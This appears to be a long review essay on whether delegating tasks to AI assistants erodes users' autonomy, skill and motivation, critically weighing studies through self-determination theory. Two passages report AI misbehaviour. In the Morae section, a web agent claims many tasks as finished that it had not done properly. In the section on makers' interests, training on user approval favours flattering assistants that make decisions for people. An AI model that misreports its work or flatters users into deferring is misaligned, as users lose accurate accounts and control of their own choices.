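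The respondents were also unusual. Wei and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists. Nearly half had a master's degree or a doctorate, and of those who reported how often they used AI, 65 percent used it many times a day. Such a sample would include few people who had tried AI and gone back to doing things themselves. The survey is useful for the range of experiences it found, but the percentages could be quite different in the general population.

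Respondents' willingness to admit using AI didn't reliably show how they felt about the work. Some were proud of it but didn't mention the AI because they feared others would think they had done nothing. The people who signed the AI's postcards may have had similar worries, and one said friends would be offended by the lack of effort. Whether Ruth tells her colleague that she had help therefore doesn't show whether she thinks of the note as hers.

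### Advisors, coaches and delegates

People can look at a goal or message and recognise it as their own, but many of the decisions an assistant makes are over in a moment. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sharing such decisions in a bargaining game. Three players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the others could accept or decline.

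The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or revise. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. All three used the same language model, and players could ignore the AI on any turn. The researchers measured each group's gains from trading as a percentage of the maximum possible. In an earlier experiment, groups with no AI had achieved 53.7 percent.

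| Kind of help | Players who would choose it for another game | Estimated change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | (comparison) |

Most players didn't want the kind of help that seemed to earn them the most. Players who preferred the Advisor often mentioned control, and one liked it because "I still have full control". Those who preferred the Delegate tended to say it saved them effort.

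However, the Delegate's advantage is uncertain. The researchers call the group's gain significant in the abstract, but it is not significant after they correct for making three comparisons (the p-value rises from .033 to .10). The estimated gain for individual players was smaller, at 2.8 points, and was not significant even before the correction. The groups without AI had also played in a separate, earlier study.

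The estimate also looks a little too high. Adding 8.4 points to 53.7 gives 62.1 percent, but AI agents achieved only 59.5 percent when the researchers simulated games in which they made every move. Players in the Delegate games used the AI for just under half of their offers. It would be odd if mixing in human bargaining improved on the AI's own results, so chance may have inflated the estimate.

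Zhu and colleagues think the Advisor and the Coach helped less because people filtered out the AI's best ideas. Players altered 29 percent of the offers they got from the Advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But accepted trades made with the Advisor's help were almost as valuable as those the Delegate made (3.20 against 3.29 in joint gains). The bigger difference was in the offers people made without AI, which were worth 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Removing people from some decisions doesn't obviously explain why they did better in the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers raised the standard of trading for everyone, but they acknowledge that stronger players may have chosen to play for themselves.

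The AI also took more than 10 seconds to answer, out of the 60 that players had for an offer. That left less time to read and revise the Advisor's suggestions, while players using the Delegate had nothing to revise. A faster Advisor might have done better.

So it isn't clear that people who preferred the Advisor were giving up much money for control. They also had good reason to be careful, since they weren't told in the instructions that the AI was better at the game than most people. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handing everything to the Delegate might reduce players' sense of autonomy and ownership, but they didn't measure either. They think the simplest explanation is a general reluctance to trust algorithms.

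The Advisor works much like the approval steps in Muse and Dots. Players liked the Advisor best and sent 71 percent of its offers unchanged. Yet the survey respondents disowned work they had only approved. Both findings can be true, because being able to refuse gives people control without making them think about what they are accepting. That hardly matters for a trade in coloured chips, and it needn't matter for a new electricity tariff if Ruth would have picked the same one anyway. But after approving a condolence note in the same way, she may not remember what it said if her colleague mentions it the next time they meet.

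## What repeated delegation does to skill and motivation

Approving one condolence note without really reading it probably does Ruth no lasting harm. If she does it every time for three years, she may find it harder to write one herself, and so hand over the next one too. Many people worry about this spiral, in which less practice leads to less skill or confidence, then to more delegation, and eventually to a reliance the person would rather not have. Experiments provide good evidence for the first step, since people who let an AI do a task tend to learn less from it. The evidence that learning less makes them delegate more comes almost entirely from self-reports.

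### Skill, confidence and interest

If Ruth has an AI assistant write all her letters, she may lose skill, so that when she writes one herself her sentences are stiff and she leaves out important news, such as a funeral. She may instead write as well as ever but lose confidence, and ask the assistant to check even a two-line thank-you note. Or she may still know that she can write a letter but find it tedious after a year of having the assistant do it.

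Self-determination theory treats loss of skill and loss of interest differently. Competence in Deci and Ryan's sense is closer to confidence than to skill, so someone whose letters have slowly got worse may feel as competent as before until the assistant stops working. Losing interest affects autonomy more directly. If Ruth used to write letters because she enjoyed it and now writes them only when she has to, her motivation is less autonomous even if her letters are just as good.

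People can also perform better without feeling more capable. Frenzel-Piasentin, Finze and Kosok (2026), in *You Don't Have To Use What The AI Suggests*, held focus groups with office and other knowledge workers. They found that AI could support people's sense of competence by helping them learn and get more done, or undermine it by making them dependent and leaving them feeling that they had lost skill. These workers could no longer tell much from good results about how well they had mastered the work.

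### Learning less

People who use AI for a task still practise parts of it. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers compared programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported much less searching through documentation, stepping through code to see what it does, and deep focus. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems on their own about as much as they did without AI. If their answers are accurate, AI mostly replaced the slow reading through which programmers come to understand a program.

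Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. All the programmers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

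The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper itself, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is fairly large, at 0.74 of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be chance. Both groups enjoyed the tasks, so the AI users couldn't tell from their enjoyment that they were learning less.

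Shen and Tamkin think people learned from their mistakes. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the groups differed most on quiz questions about finding errors. Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
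| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are far too small to rank. People also chose how to use the assistant, so curiosity may explain both why some asked more questions and why they learned more. Still, people who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that typing an answer teaches little unless people also think about it.

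People also remember delegated work less well. In the 55-student experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 85 percent of those who worked without AI accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48 percent of those who used it. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. The students without AI spent about 24 minutes on the work and the AI group about 16, so some of the difference may come from having looked at the code for longer.

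Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents, which do more of the work without the user. Consistent with this, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Giving up sooner

People may also try less hard on their own after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a sidebar where GPT-5 had the answers ready, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

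| Final three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could get those answers from GPT-5, so this removed 26 percent of the people working alone and only 3 percent of the AI group. That left the groups unequal. In the next experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

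In the experiment with a pretest, the 61 percent who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent for people who never had the AI. But participants who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89 percent. Having an AI and not using it doesn't improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these groups probably differed in ability or effort in ways the short pretest didn't detect.

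The results also don't separate skill from interest, because skipped problems count as unsolved. Skipping could account for about half of the gap in the reading experiment. A participant who has just been getting instant answers, and will receive $3.40 either way, may see no reason to struggle with the last three questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes how long people expect a task to take. Working alone would then feel harder by comparison, making it more tempting to hand over the next task. They didn't test whether this cycle occurs. They also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might fade within hours.

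Wu and colleagues measured motivation more directly in four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that about 3,500 participants did tasks such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. When people used ChatGPT for one task and then worked alone on another, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent.

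Shen and Tamkin note that the AI improved people's immediate performance, but the improvement didn't carry over to the task they did alone. That doesn't mean they got worse, so these experiments are better evidence that people lost interest than that they lost skill. The boredom may also pass quickly, since working alone may feel dullest right after using AI.

### Help nobody asked for

People's confidence may depend partly on whether they asked for an assistant's help. Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, had participants imagine they were programmers writing code. In one version, the programmer notices that the work is taking longer than usual and clicks on an assistant for help. In another, the assistant steps in unprompted. Unrequested help damaged participants' competence-based self-esteem, or their regard for themselves as capable people, more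 than requested help did.

The assistant's competence seems to matter. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) studied 199 software developers and found that unrequested help threatened their self-image only when the assistant was more competent than they were. Assistants have improved a lot since then, so more people now use one that is more competent than they are.

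*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 135 people in which unrequested help was more threatening when the task was important to their identity. Paying the internet bill isn't part of how Ruth sees herself, so she probably won't feel insulted if an assistant points out that hers has gone up. But she may well mind if it offers, unprompted, to make her condolence note warmer.

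But these findings don't fit the spiral very well. In both experiments, people who felt threatened were less willing to accept the help, which would lead them to delegate less. The research also covers reactions to a single offer, often an imaginary one. Someone who gets ten suggestions a day may stop taking them personally.

Unrequested help can also be useful. *Humans Over-rely On Help From Artificial Intelligence In Problem-Solving* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave more correct answers when the AI initiated help than when they had to ask for it, though they were also more likely to doubt an answer they had got right. *Should AI Ask First?* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) points out that many learners don't know when help would be useful and ask for too little of it. An assistant that always waited for a request would therefore leave some people without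 the help they need, even though it would spare their pride.

### When reliance feeds itself

The fullest account of the spiral comes from *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, in which Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a semester-long team project. The teachers encouraged the students to use AI. Nearly half had never done web development, and the teams had two weeks to design a web application and another two to build it.

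Many students turned to AI to get started and ended up with code they didn't understand. When it broke, they asked the AI to fix it, which gave them more of the same. When asked how the team had checked the AI's information, one student said they had tried a different AI model. Another described being completely dependent on AI and called it "my best friend and greatest enemy". Some stopped caring about the project, including one who said "prompting for four months is, like, pointless".

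Most of these students who struggled had never had the skill, so they hadn't lost it through delegation. The students were also under pressure from deadlines, and several said they used AI because they had no time to do anything else. Cassee and colleagues applied self-determination theory only after analysing what the students said. On their reading, deadlines caused much of the harm to the students' autonomy, and working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their competence. The study had no comparison group with the same deadlines and no AI, and some students thought the project was pointless anyway.

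Some students also recovered from this spiral within a few months, once they had time to learn what they were missing. After complaints, the teachers relaxed the deadlines, reduced the requirements and gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. One student used the extra time to do some research instead of asking the AI. A team whose project had "failed spectacularly" spent three hours together watching programming tutorials and used AI much more cautiously afterward. Another student still relied on AI heavily but got better at controlling it.

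In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent on it. Respondents described asking chatbots for exercise and skincare routines, and for advice on where to eat and how to comfort friends and family. They distinguished saving effort on mundane tasks from handing over their learning, decisions or emotions, and they associated handing these over with gaps in their own abilities.

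Some respondents thought their skills were fading, including a programmer who now spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Others seemed to have lost confidence more than skill. One wrote "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", but knew they could learn new things without it. Another turned to chatbots too quickly despite believing it would probably be better to do the work themselves. This is close to relying on chatbots in a way the person no longer endorses, which would be a loss of autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense.

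But most of the survey doesn't show a loss of autonomy. Milton and colleagues used self-determination theory to interpret the answers and concluded that dependence reduces autonomy, but they didn't measure autonomy. Someone can depend on a chatbot and be glad of it, and the people who felt dependent were more enthusiastic about AI than the rest. They also mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales of AI dependence. The scales may miss something, as Milton and colleagues think, but many of these people may have been only mildly dependent. Nobody tested their skills, and a survey about dependence will naturally collect stories about it.

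Neither study can show that losing skill or confidence causes people to delegate more. People with little confidence may have used AI heavily from the start, much as those with low self-efficacy lost more ownership of goals that an AI wrote for them. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. That shows how tempting AI is, but they were earning a flat fee, so finishing quickly made sense whether or not they doubted their ability.

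### Skills that are not worth keeping

A person can lose a skill and be no worse off. Plenty of people can no longer do long division or find their way with a paper map, and few feel diminished by it. The need for competence doesn't depend on any particular skill. If Ruth forgets how to fill in an insurance claim but uses the time she saves to learn to swim, her sense of competence may well grow.

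This argument is weaker when Ruth needs the skill to check the assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin worry about this with programmers, who may have to find errors in AI-written code without having learned how. Ruth needs to know enough about her bills to notice a wrong one, though she doesn't need to be able to work out the tariff herself. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are a foundation for others. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator can do the fractions.

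AI can also help people build skills. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated when AI was part of their teaching. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* hypothesizes that even depending on AI can increase students' motivation, because it makes hard tasks manageable. Both ideas are plausible for someone who would otherwise give up. A beginner who gets an explanation when no teacher is available may solve the next problem alone.

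The short experiments only modestly support this. People who asked for hints later did about as well on their own as people who had never had AI, and so did most of the programmers who asked for explanations. Only the two programmers who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions did clearly better. Careful use of AI seems to have preserved learning more than improved it. That could still be a good result for an assistant that teaches on request, if people also get more done.

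### From coursework to errands

Most of this evidence concerns people who were learning something new and took a test within the hour. Ruth has written letters and paid bills for decades, and won't forget how in two weeks. Many errands also involve little skill. Someone making a fifth refund request learns little that they didn't learn from the first four, so an assistant that handles it takes away very little practice.

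The emails and Facebook posts in Wu and colleagues' study are more like the tasks people delegate to an assistant, and the clearest downside there was boredom. The students' inability to recall their own code suggests another possible downside. Ruth may still be able to manage the household's money but no longer know when the insurance runs out. She could quickly look up the date, but only if she realized she needed to.

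Liu and colleagues cite two studies that covered longer periods or tested students later. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse on their own later, though a version that guided them instead of just giving answers reduced the harm. Barcaui found a lasting drop in performance after undergraduates used AI for coursework. Both studies are stronger evidence than a single fifteen-minute session, but they concern students who were supposed to be learning the material.

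Budzyń and colleagues came closer to testing whether people lose a skill they already have. They examined the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies become less skilled after working with AI, but the study was observational, so other changes could explain what they found. These doctors also use their skill routinely, whereas Ruth may write only two condolence notes a year. If an assistant drafts both, she gets no practice, but her ability to write one probably never depended on that practice.

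## How general-purpose assistants differ from household appliances

Some of the worry about assistants comes from research on machines that do a single job, such as making coffee. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Automating an activity takes away experiences that satisfy people's psychological needs.
2. AI assistants automate activities.
3. So AI assistants take away experiences that satisfy people's needs.

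Both premises have exceptions. People felt more competent making coffee by hand, but they reported no difference in autonomy. Few people would miss a chore like cleaning the toilet. Assistants also often leave the user to do the task. If Ruth asks one why her boiler keeps losing pressure, she may end up doing a job she would otherwise have paid someone to do.

A more modest conclusion, that assistants sometimes take over things people enjoy being good at, is probably true. But it is mostly about competence and leaves out much of what could reduce people's autonomy. A coffee machine makes coffee when someone presses the button, but it can't order beans from a shop she dislikes or tell her neighbour that she is too busy to come round. An assistant can do things like these, so research on appliances may understate the risk to autonomy. It also misses some ways assistants can increase autonomy.

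### Guessing what the user wants

When Ruth asks an assistant for "a cheap flight to Lisbon", she leaves much more open to interpretation than when she presses a button on an appliance. The assistant has to work out what she is trying to do, choose how to do it and guess any preferences she hasn't stated.

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied these guesses by giving four blind or partially sighted people an agent that operated websites for them and collecting their requests for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 of the 576 feasible tasks, but it had done only 189 of them properly. It had failed at 113. In another 107, the user had left something out, such as a travel date, and the agent had left it blank or accepted the default. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one, as when someone asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water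 and three flavours cost the same.

Participants had not known about the other options in 95 percent of the ambiguous cases the researchers raised in interviews afterwards. That figure comes from four people who each did a few tasks, and a sighted user might have spotted some of the alternatives on the screen. Agents have also improved a great deal since then, so they should fail outright less often. But even a much better agent can't reliably pick the flavour a user wants unless it asks her or has learned her tastes, and an agent that has learned them may keep buying lime long after she has stopped liking it.

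An assistant that chooses for users is more likely to reduce their autonomy, but only when they would have cared about the choice. One participant wanted the agent to point out differences and ask. The researchers then built Morae, an agent that paused when it detected a choice, and ten other people tried it alongside two agents that paused less. They felt more in control with Morae and made more choices that matched their preferences. Tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae, compared with 87 with OpenAI's agent at the time. Morae also completed more tasks, which may have improved all its ratings. One of the ten said they would be comfortable letting the agent continue without asking.

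### Speaking for the user

A coffee machine's mistake usually means a bad cup of coffee, but when an assistant writes to someone on Ruth's behalf, the recipient takes the words as hers, and she may not be able to retract them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harms of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations for three risks: that a user might come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions or take actions that should reflect her own values. At least one of these risks was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about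 software development.

Some users repeatedly asked an AI assistant what to say to a romantic interest and apparently sent its answers word for word. They also got instructions from it on how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Clear signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018 percent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret sending a text message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The risk ratings are also fairly rough. In tests, more than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

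The study is reasonable evidence that letting an AI speak for you can reduce your autonomy, mainly in personal matters. The users in the study still had to send the messages themselves, which gave them a chance to notice if something sounded wrong. An agent with standing permission to send messages would remove that chance.

### Acting unprompted and changing later

Most household appliances start only when someone switches them on, but some assistants make suggestions or start tasks unprompted. Earlier experiments found that unrequested help can threaten people's sense of competence, which is different from autonomy.

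Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, had 32 students keep a ten-day diary of their encounters with AI and what they gained and lost from them. The researchers separated deliberate uses of AI from encounters imposed on the students, such as having to talk to an AI on the phone before reaching a person. Of the 232 losses the students described, 12 percent concerned control or autonomy. Only 1 percent of the 173 gains concerned control or independence.

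Many of the autonomy losses in these figures had little to do with delegation. Students complained about hidden influence, unreliable information and feeds full of artificial content. They were also taking part in a research seminar, and some of their entries were opinions about society, such as worries about job losses. The diaries are weak evidence that AI that people haven't asked for reduces their autonomy, and weaker evidence about assistants they have chosen.

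An assistant can also change after the user has agreed to use it. A coffee machine bought in 2019 still makes coffee in much the same way, whereas about a month after launching Dots, OpenAI began testing ones that text their users first. Ruth might have been happy with the assistant she signed up for but not with the updated version. An update could also give her more control, for instance by letting her set narrower permissions, so it isn't clear whether this difference helps or harms autonomy overall.

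Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. But they studied only conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed over that period. The researchers don't know whether the new models caused the increase.

### What the maker wants

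A company that makes coffee machines may want to sell people more coffee, but it has few ways to influence them once the machine is in their kitchen. The maker of an assistant influences every answer, and the company's interests may differ from the user's.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Companies often train assistants partly on people's reactions, using a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will like better. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users rated, those with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes favoured the riskier answer. A company that trained its assistant heavily on such signals could end up with one that flatters people and makes their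 decisions for them, because people like this at the time.

Some users may have given these ratings because they wanted to be told what to do, and on Deci and Ryan's definition a person who gladly defers to someone else can still be autonomous. Whether these users were autonomous depends partly on whether they would still be glad a month later, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure. Companies also train assistants in other ways, including on written principles, so user ratings alone don't determine how an assistant behaves.

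Diefenbach and colleagues go further and say that chatbots agree with people and offer to do more because companies have programmed them to keep people engaged. They don't test this, and training chatbots on people's approval could produce the same behaviour without companies intending it. The effect on Ruth would be much the same in either case.

A company might also steer its users more directly. The Centre for Future Generations' explainer *The "Five Cs"* cites experiments in which the order of search results changed people's preferences, including how they wanted to vote, without their noticing. An assistant booking a hotel for Ruth may show her only one option. If the company earned a commission from that hotel, she might easily believe that the assistant had chosen it because it suited her. This is a possible risk, and there is no evidence here that any company does it, but a coffee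 machine could hardly steer her in a similar way.

### Help that people can argue with

Assistants also have advantages over appliances. Someone who likes grinding beans usually can't set an automatic coffee machine to leave that step to her. Ruth can ask an assistant for three dinner ideas and no recipes, find out why it suggested lentils, or tell it to stop planning dinners altogether. Some people do ask for less help than they could get, like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked only about concepts.

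Assistants can also help people do things they couldn't do before, in which case there may be no satisfying experience to lose. In a study by Peng and colleagues, participants completed 40 percent of tasks with the original agent and 25 percent with a screen reader, which reads web pages aloud. They were also about five times as fast with the agent. In the later test of Morae, a participant who knew no Chinese used a Chinese website by typing in Polish. The researchers didn't measure need satisfaction, but being able to shop without asking a relative for help would plausibly increase both competence and autonomy.

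The agent that was compared with screen readers had also been picking options without telling anyone, so the same four people gained some independence but lost some choices they didn't know they had.

### When the average describes nobody

An average can hide gains and losses like these. Suppose 80 of every 100 users gain a quarter of a point on a seven-point autonomy scale, while the other 20 lose a whole point. The average change is:

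(0.80 × 0.25) − (0.20 × 1) = 0

If a study reported only the average, assistants would appear to make no difference, even though every user's autonomy had changed and a fifth of users were clearly worse off.

Averages across tasks can mislead in the same way. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where the risks to users were lowest. An overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mostly asks about her marriage.

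People also differ in whether they want AI to do things for them. The largest survey on this covered 35,018 internet users in 35 countries in July and August 2023. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of it by Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, published in *Telematics and Informatics*. Competence was the most consistent predictor of acceptance. People who felt capable in their own lives were more willing to accept an AI as a doctor or a teacher for their child. Those who felt more autonomous were more willing to accept one as a companion or an adviser on minor mental health problems. Relatedness wasn't a reliable predictor overall, but it mattered more in some cultures.

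Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 of the same people, leaving out those who completed less than half the survey.

| What people would accept | Average agreeing | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI companion to support them in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| A chatbot to discuss a minor mental health problem | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
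| An AI teacher for their child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| A diagnosis from an AI doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Despite its name, the companion comes closest to a general-purpose assistant. The percentages are doubtful, because Dolan quotes the researchers as saying that only 32.9 percent of people in the Nordic countries would use such a companion, whereas Yankouskaya and colleagues found no country below 50.8 percent. The pattern of differences is probably more reliable than any single figure.

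The type of role and everything the researchers measured about people, such as their gender, anxiety and trust in online information, accounted for 14 percent of the variation in answers. Allowing for each person's and country's general level of willingness raised this to 59 percent. So people differed a lot, mostly for reasons the survey didn't measure.

Other research also suggests that attitudes to AI depend on the person. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors* compared British and Arab samples. In both, people who felt more in control of their lives thought AI did more for their wellbeing. But positive attitudes were linked to extraversion and conscientiousness in the Arab sample and to agreeableness in the British one.

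These differences make it risky to compare people who use assistants with people who don't. If people who already feel capable are more willing to use AI, users will report more competence than non-users even if assistants have no effect on them. The opposite could happen with tasks that mainly attract people who doubt themselves. The survey doesn't show who benefits, because it measured only willingness to use AI in imaginary roles. It also measured each need with very short questions, which people in different cultures may have understood differently.

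### People who direct their own help

General-purpose assistants are in some ways more like human assistants than household appliances. In personal assistance, disabled people recruit, train and manage their assistants, who are employees with contracts and wages rather than carers. *Politico-Epistemic Tensions Regarding Personal Assistance and Care for People with Disabilities*, a literature review, traces this arrangement to the Independent Living Movement, which campaigned for disabled people to live outside institutions.

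For *Performance management*, Porter, Shakespeare and Stöckl (2019) interviewed 30 employers and 28 assistants in Britain. They say that personal assistance differs from other care because the disabled person controls how, when and by whom she is helped. A man who can't dress himself might need the same help from a care agency as from an assistant he employs. But the agency may send whoever is on duty at whatever time suits its rota, while his own assistant comes when he wants to get up. He depends on someone else either way, but by Deci and Ryan's definition he is likely to be more autonomous with the assistant.

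Some evidence suggests that people value this control. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, describes a survey by Beatty and colleagues of people with physical disabilities. Those who hired and managed their own assistants were more satisfied with their choice and control over their care, and with their say over the assistant's hours. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so those who chose this arrangement may already have been more assertive or better at managing staff. Greater satisfaction with a service also doesn't necessarily mean greater wellbeing.

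If the comparison holds for AI, Ruth could hand over a great deal without losing autonomy, provided she directed the help. But unlike most of these employers, she could do many of the tasks herself, so she might lose practice by delegating them. A person who can't lift a saucepan doesn't lose practice at cooking when an assistant lifts it for her.

Human assistants also have feelings and interests of their own. Many of the disabled people whom Porter and colleagues interviewed thought friendship was almost unavoidable when someone helped them shower and spent days in their home. One said, "I can't act like I am an employer all the time". Friendship can satisfy the need for relatedness, but it can also make people reluctant to ask for things. *Perceptions of a self-guided web-based exercise programme for shoulder pain* describes people with spinal cord injuries who needed help with their exercises.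 Wanting to protect the relationship could stop them from asking, since the exercises added to everything else the helper did. Ruth can ask an AI to redo a letter nine times without worrying that it is tired. In that respect an AI may leave her freer than a person would, though it probably does less for her need for relatedness.

Users also have less control over an AI assistant than disabled employers have over human assistants. Disabled employers choose and train their assistants, and are often in the same room while they work. Ruth can give her AI instructions, but its maker decides how to train it and when to change it, and much of its work happens out of her sight. Porter and colleagues mention an ideal of the assistant who is as unnoticed as a wheelchair, and the objection that this ideal denies recognition to workers who are often badly paid. Software doesn't raise the problem of wages,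 but an unnoticed AI assistant can also make choices without anyone noticing.

Some people can't direct their help in this way. Kúld, Frielink and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages and disadvantages of self-determination support strategies*, asked 10 relatives and 13 professionals about supporting people with severe or profound intellectual and multiple disabilities. The panel thought good support brought mutual trust and helped both sides learn from each other. This suggests that a helper who has to work out what someone wants can still support that person's self-determination. But the answers came from the people giving the support, who may have overestimated how well they understood those receiving it. An assistant's maker could likewise overestimate how well its software identifies what users want if it doesn't ask them.

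## Testing whether a delegation costs the user autonomy

A company that asks users only about its assistant can miss a loss of autonomy. Ruth might report that her assistant is easy to use and handles her bills well, but also that she no longer has much idea what her household spends. If the company asked only about the app, it would count her as a happy customer. A test of whether delegating reduces her autonomy has to cover more than her opinion of the app. It also has to allow for the possibility that she is content with something she would object to if she knew more about it.

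### Six levels of experience

*Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) proposes METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a model that applies self-determination theory to technology. It distinguishes six levels at which a product can satisfy or frustrate people's needs.

| Level | What researchers want to know | An example from Ruth's assistant |
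|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Did she take up the product willingly, and did she expect to be able to use it? | She wanted help with paperwork, or her employer insisted |
| Interface | Do the controls meet her needs while she uses them? | Finding the setting that stops it sending email |
| Task | Does a particular task meet her needs when she does it with the product? | Approving a payment |
| Behaviour | Does the product make the wider activity more satisfying? | Managing the household's money |
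| Life | Does the product change how well her needs are met overall? | More time for swimming, or less sense of being in charge |
| Society | How does the product affect everyone, including people who don't use it? | Friends receive letters she didn't write |

A product can do well at one level and badly at another. Peters and colleagues point out that someone may enjoy an exercise app without becoming keener to exercise. Someone else may master her calendar software but feel overwhelmed by seeing all her appointments on one screen. A casual game can be so satisfying that it takes time away from friends and leaves the player less able to live by her own values. Self-driving cars might improve their owners' lives while ruining the livelihoods of taxi and lorry drivers.

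Beyond these illustrations, there is some evidence that the levels conflict. In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction*, Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,221 people who used Facebook, TikTok or one of two university learning platforms, Blackboard and Moodle. They asked about autonomy in the interface, such as whether people could customise the product, and autonomy in life, such as whether the product made it harder to find time for what mattered to them. Among TikTok users, 9 percent reported high autonomy satisfaction with the interface but high autonomy frustration in life, compared with 5 percent each for Facebook and Blackboard and 3 percent for Moodle.

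The TikTok figure represents fewer than 30 people, and "high" meant anything above the middle of the scale, so some of them may have been only mildly frustrated. Three of the four researchers had created METUX. Still, a company that looked only at the interface would have counted all these people as successes.

It would not have learned much more from asking how satisfied people were with the product. Autonomy frustration in life correlated with satisfaction at only −.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Autonomy satisfaction with the interface correlated at .44, or about 19 percent. People's opinion of a product therefore seems to reflect its controls much more than whether it gets in the way of their lives. (The link with frustration would also look weak if few users felt much of it to begin with.)

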